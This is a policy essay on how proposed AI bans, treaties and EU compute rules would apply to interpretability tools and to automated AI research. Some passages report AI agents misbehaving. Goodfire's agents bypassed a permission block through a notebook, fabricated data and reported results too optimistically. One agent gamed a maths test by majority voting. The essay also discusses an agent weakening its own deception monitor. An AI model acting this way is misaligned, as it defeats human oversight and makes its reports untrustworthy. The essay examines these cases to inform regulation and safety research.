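The ban on systems that can deceive people could cause more trouble for interpretability. To test a lie detector, researchers need a model that lies, and they may have to create one on purpose, as with the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden objective. If the ban applies to any system that can deceive, it could cover the models researchers use to test their tools. According to the press release, the new department would also monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal. It would need good detection tools to do that, and therefore a lawful way to test them.

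### Whether the limits catch harmless work

Critics usually object that rules of this kind stop work that was never dangerous. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up some beneficial uses of AI, and they accept that loss because they think the alternative carries an unacceptable risk of human extinction. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower will see less reason to accept the loss.

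Thresholds reduce the burden of limits on training without requiring anyone to judge intentions. The treaty's thresholds would exempt probes and ordinary autoencoders outright, and the carve-outs could cover the few runs that exceed them. The complaint is stronger against Article VIII, which has no threshold to protect a student with a new training method for home computers.

It also has more force against the bill, because the bill's threshold does not protect a small fine-tuning run on a large model. One reason to be strict about such runs is that a slightly retrained copy of a very capable model is still very capable, and the retraining can weaken its safeguards, as it apparently did for the Qwen3 oracle. An exception for decoders could address this concern by limiting the size of the run and requiring the developer to keep the copy inside the company. An inspector could look into both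 conditions without having to judge the researcher's sincerity.

Without an exception, researchers could try to read a covered model's activations with a decoder built from a smaller model. Meng and colleagues' linear map is only a partial precedent because it connected a small model to a larger decoder, and this workaround would need the reverse.

The bill "faces long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Tom's Guide reports in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* that it remains in committee, so its sponsors have time to clarify the wording, and they have good reason to. The Standard reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people who recklessly breach certain provisions, so a researcher who can't tell whether adding LoRA weights to a copy "modifies"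 a covered system is unlikely to take the risk, even if a court would have allowed it.

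## The view that only a loop back into a general model counts

A rule aimed at loops would give that researcher a clearer answer, because it would depend on where the decoder's answers go rather than which weights were trained. On this view, "AI improving AI" means that an AI system's work makes the same model or its successor more capable, with little or no human decision in between. Training a probe, dictionary or decoder usually doesn't meet that definition by itself. A company could train a 94-billion-weight transcoder, or have an agent train a thousand probes overnight, and the rule wouldn't apply until the results helped to change a general-purpose model.

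The argument for counting only the loop is that its gains compound. Suppose that developing a model takes 12 months and that each new model makes work on the next one 1.2 times as fast. The second model then takes 10 months, the third 8.3 and the fourth 6.9. If this continued forever, any number of generations would fit into six years, though real development would run into other limits, such as the supply of chips. If a tool instead made the work 1.2 times as fast only once, every model after the first would take 10 months, and only seven generations would fit into six years. A sparse autoencoder that helps researchers understand models faster is like this one-time tool unless its results help to build a model that is better at research.

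### How the proposals word it

The idea predates the bills of 2026. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Beijing in March 2024 and called for limits that no AI system should cross. The meeting was one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which has no legal force, no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The same red line covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

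Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would turn a similar idea into law. Stan, citing CNBC's account of a summary, reports that it would ban models that "recursively self-improve" and models that, on their own, change their main goals or the controls used to contain them or shut them down. Even once federal safeguards were in place, an agency would have to approve any such activity. The day before CNBC's report, Khanna discussed a treaty with China and the Sanders bill on television. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that he described self-improving AI as AI that human beings no longer train, saying "It's AI that can train itself." He does not appear to have published or introduced his own bill by early December. EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* reports that in a speech that month he listed "a global pause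 on RSI" (recursive self-improvement) among his principles for a treaty.

Abdul El-Sayed, the 2026 Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed a ban on recursive self-improvement in a campaign plan called "AI Under Control". Common Dreams explains the term as the process by which "AI models develop more sophisticated versions of themselves", though the plan may define it differently. El-Sayed has also called for a pause on advanced AI development until a new agency exists, so his programme would restrict more than self-improvement loops.

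Two other texts use similar language but ban nothing. One is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced in late August 2026. It would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to track how AI systems "autonomously research and develop subsequent AI models", according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides's office. Evaluators could ask developers for estimates of "work completed without human review". Harrigan's office says participation in the evaluations would remain voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

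The bill responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from employees of leading AI companies. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counted 1,224 signers at first, and Whitesides's office later put the number above 1,300. The letter asks the US government to support international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause, and Fortune (2026) calls its language careful and slightly vague. Because the letter refers to automated AI development in general, it could cover agents that train autoencoders, but it asks only for the means to slow that work if governments later decide to.

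California's proposal could restrict work that falls outside its own definition of recursive self-improvement. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes as a scenario in which "an AI model can design its own successor without human input". That definition leaves out nearly all interpretability work. But according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the cap would limit how much computing power a company can devote to having AIs do AI research. Unless the state excluded interpretability, an agent training a deception probe would count toward the same limit as an agent writing the successor's training code. The recommendations are not yet law, and the legislature was due to return on December 7.

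Of the proposals in Congress with published wording, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democratic representatives and one Republican, comes closest to a rule on loops. It would let CAISI make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, argue that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research, but note that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. The president also opposes binding rules. According to Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, while Democrats will have 56 and at least 250 after the November elections.

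### What is improved, who acts and who approves

These texts differ on what an AI system has to improve. Khanna's remarks concern a model that trains itself. The Monitoring Act concerns later models, which need not be versions of the model doing the work. The Beijing statement doesn't require any improvement, because a new system of merely "similar" abilities is enough to cross its red line.

The wording matters for activation decoders. Suppose an agent makes a copy of itself and fine-tunes the copy to answer questions about activations. Doing this without human approval and assistance would apparently cross the Beijing red line, because the agent has copied itself and the copy probably keeps many of its abilities. El-Sayed's ban, as Common Dreams describes it, would apply only if the decoder were more sophisticated than the original, and it is doubtful that a copy that has only learned to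 read activations qualifies. Probes, autoencoders and transcoders don't raise this problem under either wording, because none of them has abilities similar to a language model's.

The texts also differ on how much the AI must do alone. Khanna described AI that human beings no longer train, which means complete automation, and added that nobody can currently build such a system. AI agents were already training autoencoders and writing code when he said this, so he presumably doesn't regard either activity as recursive self-improvement. His remark is better evidence of what he wants to ban than the short summary of his bill is, although a court would look at the bill's final text.

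The human's role varies most. The Monitoring Act would measure work done without human review, and a person can review work after an agent has finished it. The Beijing statement requires explicit human approval beforehand, as well as human assistance. It doesn't define assistance, so supplying the computers might be enough, or a person might have to do a real share of the research.

Khanna's ban on models that change their own controls could cover some interpretability work even if it doesn't feed back into a general model. A probe used as a monitor may be part of how a company contains a model. If an agent refitted the deception probe that monitors its own activations and deployed the new version without asking, it would be changing one of its own containment controls. This would not make any general-purpose model more capable, and it might make the probe more accurate. There is still good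 reason to forbid it, because the agent could also make the probe worse at detecting the agent's deception.

### Four cases

None of the proposals discusses the jobs in the table below, so the results are inferences from their wording.

| Case | What the work improves | Human decision before the improvement takes effect | Result on the loop view |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent fits a probe and a human reads the result | The probe | The human decides what to do with the result | Outside |
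| An agent trains a dictionary that another agent uses | The dictionary | None between the two agents | Outside until the second agent's work changes a general-purpose model |
| A probe's scores select training data for the next model | The next model, if the selection works | Depends on who adopts the scores and approves the training run | Inside if no human decides; disputed if one does |
| An agent improves the assistant's own interpretability toolkit | The assistant's tools, but not its weights | Depends on whether a human reviews the tools before the assistant uses them | Unclear, because "itself" could mean the weights or the whole system |

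The second case has no human between the two agents, but automation alone doesn't make a loop. The second agent might use the dictionary to label features and write a report that nobody acts on. Or it might find a feature linked to careless coding, remove the documents that activate it from the successor's training data, and start the run. Only the latter would be a loop, though the dictionary could be identical in both. The first agent can't know which will happen, so a rule of this kind has to apply to the use of the dictionary rather than its training. This distinction matters less for the Monitoring Act, because developers could include both agents' work in their estimates of what happened without human review, and reporting a harmless job has little downside.

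In the third case, suppose the company scores every candidate document with a deception probe and discards those with high scores. If an agent devises the filter, applies it and launches the training run, an AI has shaped its successor without a human decision. If an engineer tests the filter, adopts it and approves the run, the work falls outside California's definition because there is human input, and it also seems to satisfy the Beijing statement. Someone who cares mainly about speed might still count it as a loop, since the AI's work helped produce a better model sooner.

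The definition at the start of this section requires the successor to become more capable, so one that is only more honest does not count. Experiments would have to show how often interpretability results make a successor more capable. This question does not arise under the Beijing wording, because a successor of similar ability is enough.

The fourth case is the hardest. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* comes close to it: in that project, Claude tried new autoencoder designs largely without supervision. Suppose an agent saves an improved design to a library that all its later sessions load. The agent is now better at interpretability research, although its weights have not changed. Khanna's "AI that can train itself" would probably not cover this, because the agent receives no training. The Beijing statement could, because it refers to a system that improves itself,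 and a system can reasonably include its tools.

One way to decide is for a developer to give the assistant the same tests of general AI research with and without the new library. The Monitoring Act would already have federal evaluators test a model's ability to do such research, so the comparison would need only a second run. A library that speeds up autoencoder training would probably make little difference to the results. A general method for finding faster training code might make a large difference, and it would be hard to justify treating that method as an interpretability tool, even if the agent discovered it while working on autoencoders.

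### Loops made of harmless steps

Critics of this view can point out that a loop may contain no step that looks dangerous. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI's description of one such loop, the development of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the new model's training run. Codex also tracked patterns during training, proposed fixes, and built applications that helped the researchers understand how the model's behaviour differed from that of earlier models. Early versions of the model helped improve the training of later versions.

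The applications for comparing models are similar in purpose to interpretability tools, and OpenAI lists them among the ways Codex helped. OpenAI doesn't conclude that a ban should cover such tools, but a critic could. Understanding how a model fails is often the first step towards fixing it. If a rule applies only when someone makes the fix, a company can automate all the work before it, and the fix itself may be a few lines of code that filter a dataset.

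There is also no obvious point at which a human-run project becomes an automated one. Humans might make all 100 of the research decisions needed to build one model, then 80 for the next, then 50, then 10. Each change is small, and the company never starts doing something it wasn't already doing. Khanna's remarks would apply at the end of this process, when humans have stopped training the system. Wiblin's standard for full recursive self-improvement is slightly looser and requires AIs to do essentially all of the work on their successors. By then a large part of the speedup might already have happened. This is the best argument for Anthropic's waiting period, which takes effect well before full automation.

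Defenders of the loop view can reply that a ban on every step would end automated safety research. An agent that checks a probe for errors or summarises the scientific literature takes a step that could indirectly help to build a better model. The Beijing scientists evidently didn't want to forbid such work, since they call in their statement for investment in "automating model evaluation with appropriate human oversight". They also ask developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

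A cap or threshold could slow the whole process without banning each step. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that governments first define when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research towards "activities that make further automation safer". An agent that trains deception probes would fit that description well, although Fist and colleagues do not mention such agents when they set out the idea. They are also unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm.

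Their approach handles gradual automation better than a rule that applies only once no humans are involved. But somebody still has to decide which research is risky and which makes automation safer, so the company's stated purpose matters again. California's cap on computing power would avoid that judgement if it counted all AI research alike. A company near its limit would then have to choose between agents that study models and agents that improve them, and competition would favour the agents that improve them.

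### Approval in name only

A rule that depends on human approval can fail even when a human approves everything. Suppose an agent proposes 400 experiments a day and one researcher must approve each one. In an eight-hour day, the researcher has 72 seconds per experiment, enough to read a title and perhaps a summary. The researcher explicitly approves every experiment, but the agent makes most of the real decisions. The SAFE AI Act's requirement of "meaningful" oversight seems intended for situations like this, and a regulator would have to specify how much attention is enough.

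Approval is also worth little if the system misleads the person who gives it. AI company employees have warned that new models are becoming able to "trick" their overseers, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The Beijing statement includes another red line, against systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about how likely or able they are to cross the others. A researcher who approves an agent's data filter probably relies on the agent's own report of the probe's accuracy. If that report is wrong, approving the filter doesn't give the researcher control over what the successor learns.

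The loop view allows more careful review, an advantage its defenders could emphasize more. Reviewers who had to approve every probe and dictionary would spread their attention over thousands of jobs. If they had to approve only results that enter the training of a general-purpose model, they would make far fewer decisions and could spend days on each rather than seconds. The engineer in the third case could refit the probe independently, read a sample of the discarded documents, and ask why the agent chose that filter.

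Even a careful review of this kind can miss harmful documents. Suppose the filter selects a million documents and the engineer reads 300 of them at random. If 1% are harmful, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only one in 10,000 is harmful, the chance falls to about 3%, even though the set contains 100 harmful documents. A better check might be to train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and compare their behaviour before approving the large run. That would take more work than signing an approval, but it would test how the filter changes the next model, which is the effect the rule is meant to cover.

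## How large the training runs are

Several of the proposals limit training by the number of operations, so their effect on interpretability depends partly on how much compute its training runs use. The treaty sets thresholds of 10²² FLOP for reporting, 10²³ for retraining existing models and 10²⁴ for new ones, and the House bill reportedly sets one at 10²⁵. Probes and ordinary dictionaries are far below all four. A full suite of dictionaries can pass 10²², and so can a single dictionary for a very large target model, depending on what the rule counts.

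### Two formulas

Training a module with P weights on T tokens takes about

6 × P × T

operations. For each token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations. Working out the gradient takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula for training many language models.

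Producing the activations means running the frozen target, which needs no gradient. If the target has N weights, this takes about

2 × N × T

operations. Both formulas err on the high side for autoencoders. An encoder doesn't have to trace the gradient back to its own input, and a researcher who records layer 20 of 42 can stop the target there and save about half the work.

### One dictionary for a 9-billion-weight model

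The smallest dictionaries that *Gemma Scope* lists for Gemma 2 9B have 16,384 entries and were trained on 4 billion tokens. An activation in that model has 3,584 numbers, and each entry stores two lists of that length, so each dictionary has 2 × 16,384 × 3,584 weights, or about 117 million.

- Training the dictionary: 6 × 117 million × 4 billion ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP
- Running the target: 2 × 9 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

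Running the frozen model takes about 25 times as much computation as training the dictionary. Together they take less than 1% of 10²² FLOP. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for 16 H100 chips, the whole job would take about 80 minutes.

Two figures in *Gemma Scope* can be used to check these numbers. *Gemma Scope* reports that 8 billion activations from one place in the 9B model take up about 100 tebibytes of disk space at four bytes per number. Activations of 3,584 numbers each would take up 104 tebibytes. The paper also reports that one training step on a dictionary with about 131,000 entries took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, using 50.8% of their capacity. Each step processed 4,096 tokens. The first formula fits these figures if each chip has a top speed of about 126 trillion operations per second, which is close to Google's official figure of 123 trillion.

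### Probes, larger dictionaries and decoders

The next table applies the formulas to other modules for the same target. The probe estimate uses 4,000 labelled prompts, as in Smith and colleagues' test, and assumes 500 tokens per prompt and 100 passes through the recorded activations. The decoder estimate uses Karvonen and colleagues' 65 million training tokens and assumes that the target processes about as many tokens as the decoder.

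| Module | Training the module (FLOP) | Running the target (FLOP) | Total as a share of 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 9 × 10⁹ | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0004% |
| Activation decoder | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.05% |
| Dictionary with 16,384 entries, 4 billion tokens | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7% |
| Dictionary with 131,072 entries, 8 billion tokens | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 2% |
| Dictionary with 1,048,576 entries, 16 billion tokens | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 10% |

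Training even the million-entry dictionary takes only 1% of 10²³ FLOP, 0.1% of 10²⁴ and 0.01% of 10²⁵. The dictionary has 7.5 billion weights, almost as many as the target, so training it takes more computation than running the target. The two take equal computation when a module has a third as many weights as its target, or about 420,000 entries for this target.

The decoder is the only module in the table that can hold a conversation, yet only the probe takes less compute to train. The decoder needs few tokens because it is fine-tuned from a pretrained language model, while a dictionary starts from random numbers and needs billions. A compute limit is therefore a poor way to find the interpretability tools that most resemble general-purpose models. Even for a target with a trillion weights, training a decoder on the same number of tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, a twentieth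 of the lowest threshold.

### The largest single modules

Training some single modules takes close to 10²² FLOP or more. By the first formula, the 94-billion-weight cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base would reach that level after about 18 billion tokens.

Dictionaries for frontier models can be even larger. The largest one Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 had 16 million entries and used 40 billion tokens. OpenAI has not published the length of GPT-4's activations, but they are presumably longer than Gemma 2 9B's. Using Gemma 2 9B's length, the formula gives 2.8 × 10²² FLOP. By this estimate, training the dictionary had already exceeded the treaty's reporting threshold in 2024.

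The formula can overstate the computation, however, because most entries of a sparse module are inactive for any given token, and well-written code can skip them. With TopK, the computer still has to calculate every entry's score to find the largest ones, but that is only about a sixth of the formula's total. Skipping inactive entries helps more in modules that span many layers. McDougall and colleagues report that the number of operations for their multi-layer modules would ordinarily grow with the square of the number of layers, but with sparse code it grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

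A rule therefore has to specify whether it counts the operations in the formula or those the chips perform. Article II, on If Anyone Builds It, refers to operations "done", which suggests it counts those the chips perform. The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute from either the model's design or the use of its chips, and expects the estimate to be accurate to within 30%. For a very sparse module, the two methods could give results that differ by far more than 30%.

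### Whether running the frozen target counts

Counting the forward passes (the runs that produce activations) doesn't push any dictionary in the table over a threshold for a 9-billion-weight target, but it can for a much larger one. If a target uses a trillion weights per token and its activations have 20,000 numbers, training a 16,384-entry dictionary on 8 billion tokens would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. Running the target would take another 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, which would put the job above the threshold if counted. For 8 billion tokens, the forward passes alone reach the threshold once the target uses 625 billion weights per token. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so their total size can exceed 625 billion weights without the forward passes reaching the threshold.

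Article II leaves this open. Running a frozen model doesn't optimise anything itself, but it supplies the data for an optimisation process. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that FLOP counting still has technical ambiguities and needs more precise definitions.

The European Commission has more detailed rules, but they were written for general-purpose models, so applying them to dictionaries is an inference. When a developer trains a model on synthetic data that is not public, the computation used to generate that data counts towards the model's cumulative total, even for data the developer discards. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. Recorded activations are similar to synthetic data, since one model produces them and another learns from them, so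 by analogy the forward passes that produce them would count towards the dictionary's total.

These training runs probably would not count towards the target's total. The guidelines exclude purely diagnostic work that doesn't enhance the model's capabilities, such as evaluations. They also exclude the training of auxiliary models, although their examples are the reward models and value functions used in reinforcement learning, not interpretability tools.

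A good reason not to exempt frozen models altogether is that a company could use a large one to write training data for a smaller language model, and that computation could contribute a lot to the smaller model's abilities. A narrower exemption could cover forward passes that only supply activations to a module that cannot generate language. Probes, autoencoders and transcoders would qualify, but decoders that generate language would not. The exemption would also have to address training with the loss computed at the target model's output, because such training has no separate stage of recording activations to leave out of the count.

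### The compute behind Gemma Scope

The case for requiring reports is stronger for whole suites. *Gemma Scope* describes more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 if each sparsity level counts separately, and says that they took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the first formula gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP for its training. The suite therefore took more than about 6.3 × 10²² FLOP.

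Google DeepMind's announcement (2024) gives a second estimate, about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B. That model trained on 8 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. The two estimates agree closely and put the suite at about six times the treaty's reporting threshold but below the other three thresholds.

Nearly all of this computation seems to have gone into training the dictionaries. Applying the first formula to every dictionary in the paper's list, with five sparsity settings each, gives about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Running each target once over its tokens adds about 10²¹ FLOP, less than 2% of the total for the suite. For a single small dictionary, running the target takes most of the computation, but the researchers saved the activations and reused them many times.

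The saved activations took up about 20 pebibytes of disk. The researchers estimate that storing them for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. A university group without that much storage might have to run the target model separately for each dictionary, so its total would be higher for the same result under a rule that counts forward passes.

### One run or hundreds

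One part of the suite shows the effect of both counting rules. For Gemma 2 9B, the researchers trained a 131,072-entry dictionary at three places in each of the 42 layers, for a total of 126 dictionaries at each sparsity setting. The table gives approximate FLOP for one sparsity setting, assuming that every activation has 3,584 numbers.

| What counts | Each dictionary is a separate run | All 126 are one run |
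|---|---|---|
| Training the dictionaries only | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 5.7 × 10²¹ |
| Training, and one run of the target shared by all | At most 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 5.8 × 10²¹ |
| Training, and a separate run of the target for each | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 × 10²² |

Only the bottom-right figure exceeds 10²² FLOP. If all five sparsity settings are counted, every figure in the right-hand column exceeds it, because training alone then takes 2.8 × 10²² FLOP. The left-hand column stays the same. For a suite, whether to add up the dictionaries therefore matters more than how to treat forward passes.

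Article II's clause on hyperparameter searches gives some support to counting the 2,000 dictionaries as one training run. Counting them together also prevents a company from dividing one large run into many small ones on paper. If they count as one run, the treaty would require a report and approval before training starts. In Scher and colleagues' later version of the agreement, American and Chinese on-site inspectors would both have to approve in writing.

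Counting each dictionary separately fits the purpose of the thresholds better. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but it uses FLOP because developers can estimate it before training. More computation usually makes a language model more capable, whereas training a second dictionary doesn't improve the first, and even 2,000 dictionaries together can't generate text.

A rule can prevent developers from artificially splitting a training run without adding up unrelated modules. The European Commission counts the computation used to train any existing weights that a developer merges into a model or starts from. Under such a rule, the total for a language model trained in ten stages would include all ten, while independently trained dictionaries would be counted separately. The total for McDougall and colleagues' cross-layer transcoders would include some computation from the single-layer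 modules they started from, which seems reasonable.

Numerical precision could also change the result. Gemma Scope used 32-bit numbers. Article II counts either the operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. It doesn't define equivalence, but its measure of chip performance is proportional to the number of bits. If one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, the suite's total is about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That would exceed the limit for post-training, but not the limit of 10²⁴ for newly created dictionaries. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

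### The scale of Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind says its second suite involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion weights. If each module trained on 8 billion tokens, as most of the first suite's dictionaries did, a trillion weights would take 4.8 × 10²² FLOP by the first formula. The actual count is over a trillion, so the total would be higher, and it would reach 10²³ FLOP if the count were slightly more than two trillion.

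This estimate is rough. The number of tokens may have been different, and the sparse code reduced the work for multi-layer modules. The end-to-end phase that McDougall and colleagues applied to a few modules would have added to the work. For a module halfway through the target, that phase takes about four operations per target weight for each token rather than two, because the computer must run the upper layers again with the reconstruction inserted and then trace gradients back through them.

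The suite covers target models of five sizes, each in a base and a chat version, with hundreds of modules for each. Counting the whole suite as one training run would make the measured size depend partly on how much the researchers chose to release together.

### The European one-third rule

Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. It then has duties such as documenting the change, but it doesn't have to stop. The guidelines aren't binding, though the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

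Fitting a probe or dictionary to recorded activations doesn't modify the target model, so the one-third rule would not apply. The probe or dictionary would not normally count as a general-purpose model either. The Commission's test requires more than 10²³ FLOP of training and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. A dictionary of any size can do none of these. Even if someone wrongly treated all of Gemma Scope as a modification of Gemma 2 9B, its training compute, at 15% of that model's, would be less than half of the threshold.

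A decoder built from that model does modify a copy of it. The copy has as many weights as the original, so if training updates all of them, a third of the computation means a third of the tokens. The threshold is then about 2.7 trillion tokens. An Activation Oracle is trained on 65 million, about 40,000 times fewer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases.

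A company that can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a fixed threshold instead: a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. Training an oracle on 65 million tokens would take far less compute than either threshold.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. A fixed threshold would be stricter on decoders for large models than on decoders for small ones, even if both were trained on the same data. The House bill is stricter still on decoders for large models, because its reported threshold depends on the size of the original model.

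The guidelines also exclude computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. If researchers study a model's features and use what they learn to train its successor, the computation used in the study doesn't count towards the successor's total. The wording doesn't clearly cover a study in which an AI agent both learns the lesson and changes the successor's training.

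## How much of the training AI agents carry out

If a rule treats lessons learnt by humans differently from lessons learnt by agents, it matters which parts of the work agents can do. Building and using an interpretability tool takes six steps: choosing a layer and data, writing the training code, running and tuning it, judging the result, selecting a module or feature to rely on, and interpreting it. Some agents train modules, while others only search dictionaries that people trained earlier, and success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other. The assistant models in these experiments all had fixed weights.

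### Choosing the layer and the data

People still make most of these choices. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, the author supplied the artificial activations, the score to improve and a list of ideas. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Sakana AI in which coding agents propose hypotheses, run experiments and write papers. One of its tasks was to improve sparse autoencoders for two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. People prepared that task by hand, including the starting autoencoder and the tests. The system also has an agent that drafts tasks from a short description. This agent can handle simple problems, such as packing circles into a space, but may fail on larger ones.

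Agents have more say over the data when the module is small. Balasubramanian and Feizi built HARP, an agent that searches recorded activations. When it needs a probe for a particular concept, HARP writes its own set of nearly identical sentences, only some of which contain the concept. But the researchers chose the layer, because an existing autoencoder worked well on it.

### Writing the code and running the training

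The Claude experiment is the clearest case of an agent training modules. Each autoencoder took about 20 minutes to train on one processor, so Claude could propose a change, code it, run it and write a report many times a day. The main score was F1, which is high when a feature is active on the right inputs and no others. The best earlier design scored 0.88. Claude's designs reached 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day, with occasional input from the author. A logistic regression probe, which has the advantage of learning from labels, also scored 0.97.

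Five changes produced the gain. Two were already options in the author's code, and the author had suggested one of them. The third was the author's idea, which Claude implemented. Claude found the other two in published papers without prompting. One of these made very little difference, and the other came from a 2010 paper on sparse coding that the author had never heard of. An ordinary encoder selects the active features once. Claude's version also encodes the part of the input that the first selection failed to reconstruct, adds 0.3 times the result to the original scores, and selects the active features again. When the author tried this on language models, it broke with the multiplier at 0.3, and at lower values any benefit was hard to tell from noise.

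Lange and colleagues automated more of the process. One agent writes a hypothesis and a checklist for testing it, and another writes the code and runs the training. The system also selects the module, by keeping the highest-scoring program that passes a correctness check. They tried 14 combinations of language model and coding software, for 20 rounds each. A round of the autoencoder task could use two H100 chips for an hour, so 20 rounds come to 40 chip-hours, or less than 2% of the treaty's reporting threshold.

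Google researchers automated the design of probes with AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The search started from a simple script for a probe with an attention mechanism. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, it closed about half the gap in test error between that probe and the best possible one. For instance, if the first probe were wrong on 4% of examples and the best possible probe on 2%, the search would have found one that was wrong on 3%. People still designed the environment, ran a small search first, investigated why results on held-out data lagged behind the score, and fixed computing bottlenecks as they scaled up the search.

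These modules were quick to train, and each had a clear score. None of the experiments involved a cross-layer transcoder or a suite of hundreds of dictionaries. According to its author, the Claude experiment would probably not have gone as well with autoencoders for language models, where properly testing a single design change can cost more than $1,000.

An agent that launches its own runs can also get around restrictions. *You and Your Research Agent*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes Scribe, an agent that the company uses for experiments. Scribe runs code in a notebook, a document that combines code with its results. Goodfire has seen agents try to install software the normal way, get blocked by a permission setting, and then realise they could do it through the notebook. A rule that relies on human approval would need to close every such route.

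### Judging the result

Agents are less reliable at judging their results than at producing them. In one round of the Claude experiment, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake only after the author told it to check whether the code was running.

Goodfire's agents make similar mistakes, nearly always on the optimistic side. Some generated artificial data when a bug kept them from finishing the real experiment. Others described an F1 score of 0.5 as meaningful, or accepted an accuracy of 100% without suspecting an error. Goodfire has had some success using a second language model as a critic, and in one case GPT-5 found a mistake in Claude Sonnet 4's code. But the company says human checking is still the main limit on how many experiments its agents can usefully run.

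Luck can also look like progress in an automated search. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and chance alone gives each measured score a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 100 will look about 2.5 points better than the original. A co-author of the Gemini probe paper, commenting on the Claude experiment, suspects that many reported gains from automated research are noise of this kind, and says that a large early improvement in the AlphaEvolve search was too. The Gemini team could tell because the new probes improved less on separate test data than they had in the search. The rise in Claude's score from 0.88 to 0.97 seems too large to be only luck, but the experiment's author suspects that the changes partly suit the one artificial model Claude worked on.

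Even the standard tests for autoencoders on language models are in doubt. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures, including targeted probe perturbation. Lange and colleagues, who took their autoencoder tests from SAEBench, report that a more complex encoder reduced the reconstruction error but did worse on a feature-perturbation measure. If that measure was targeted probe perturbation, the apparent trade-off may mean little.

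An agent may also raise its score by changing how the model is tested. Another of Lange and colleagues' tasks was to improve the training of a language model for mathematics. In two of the three runs with one agent, the agent's program had the trained model answer each problem several times and take the most common answer. This raised the measured accuracy without improving the training. The instructions had not ruled this out, and the automated checks did not detect it. The researchers found it only when they inspected the programs by hand.

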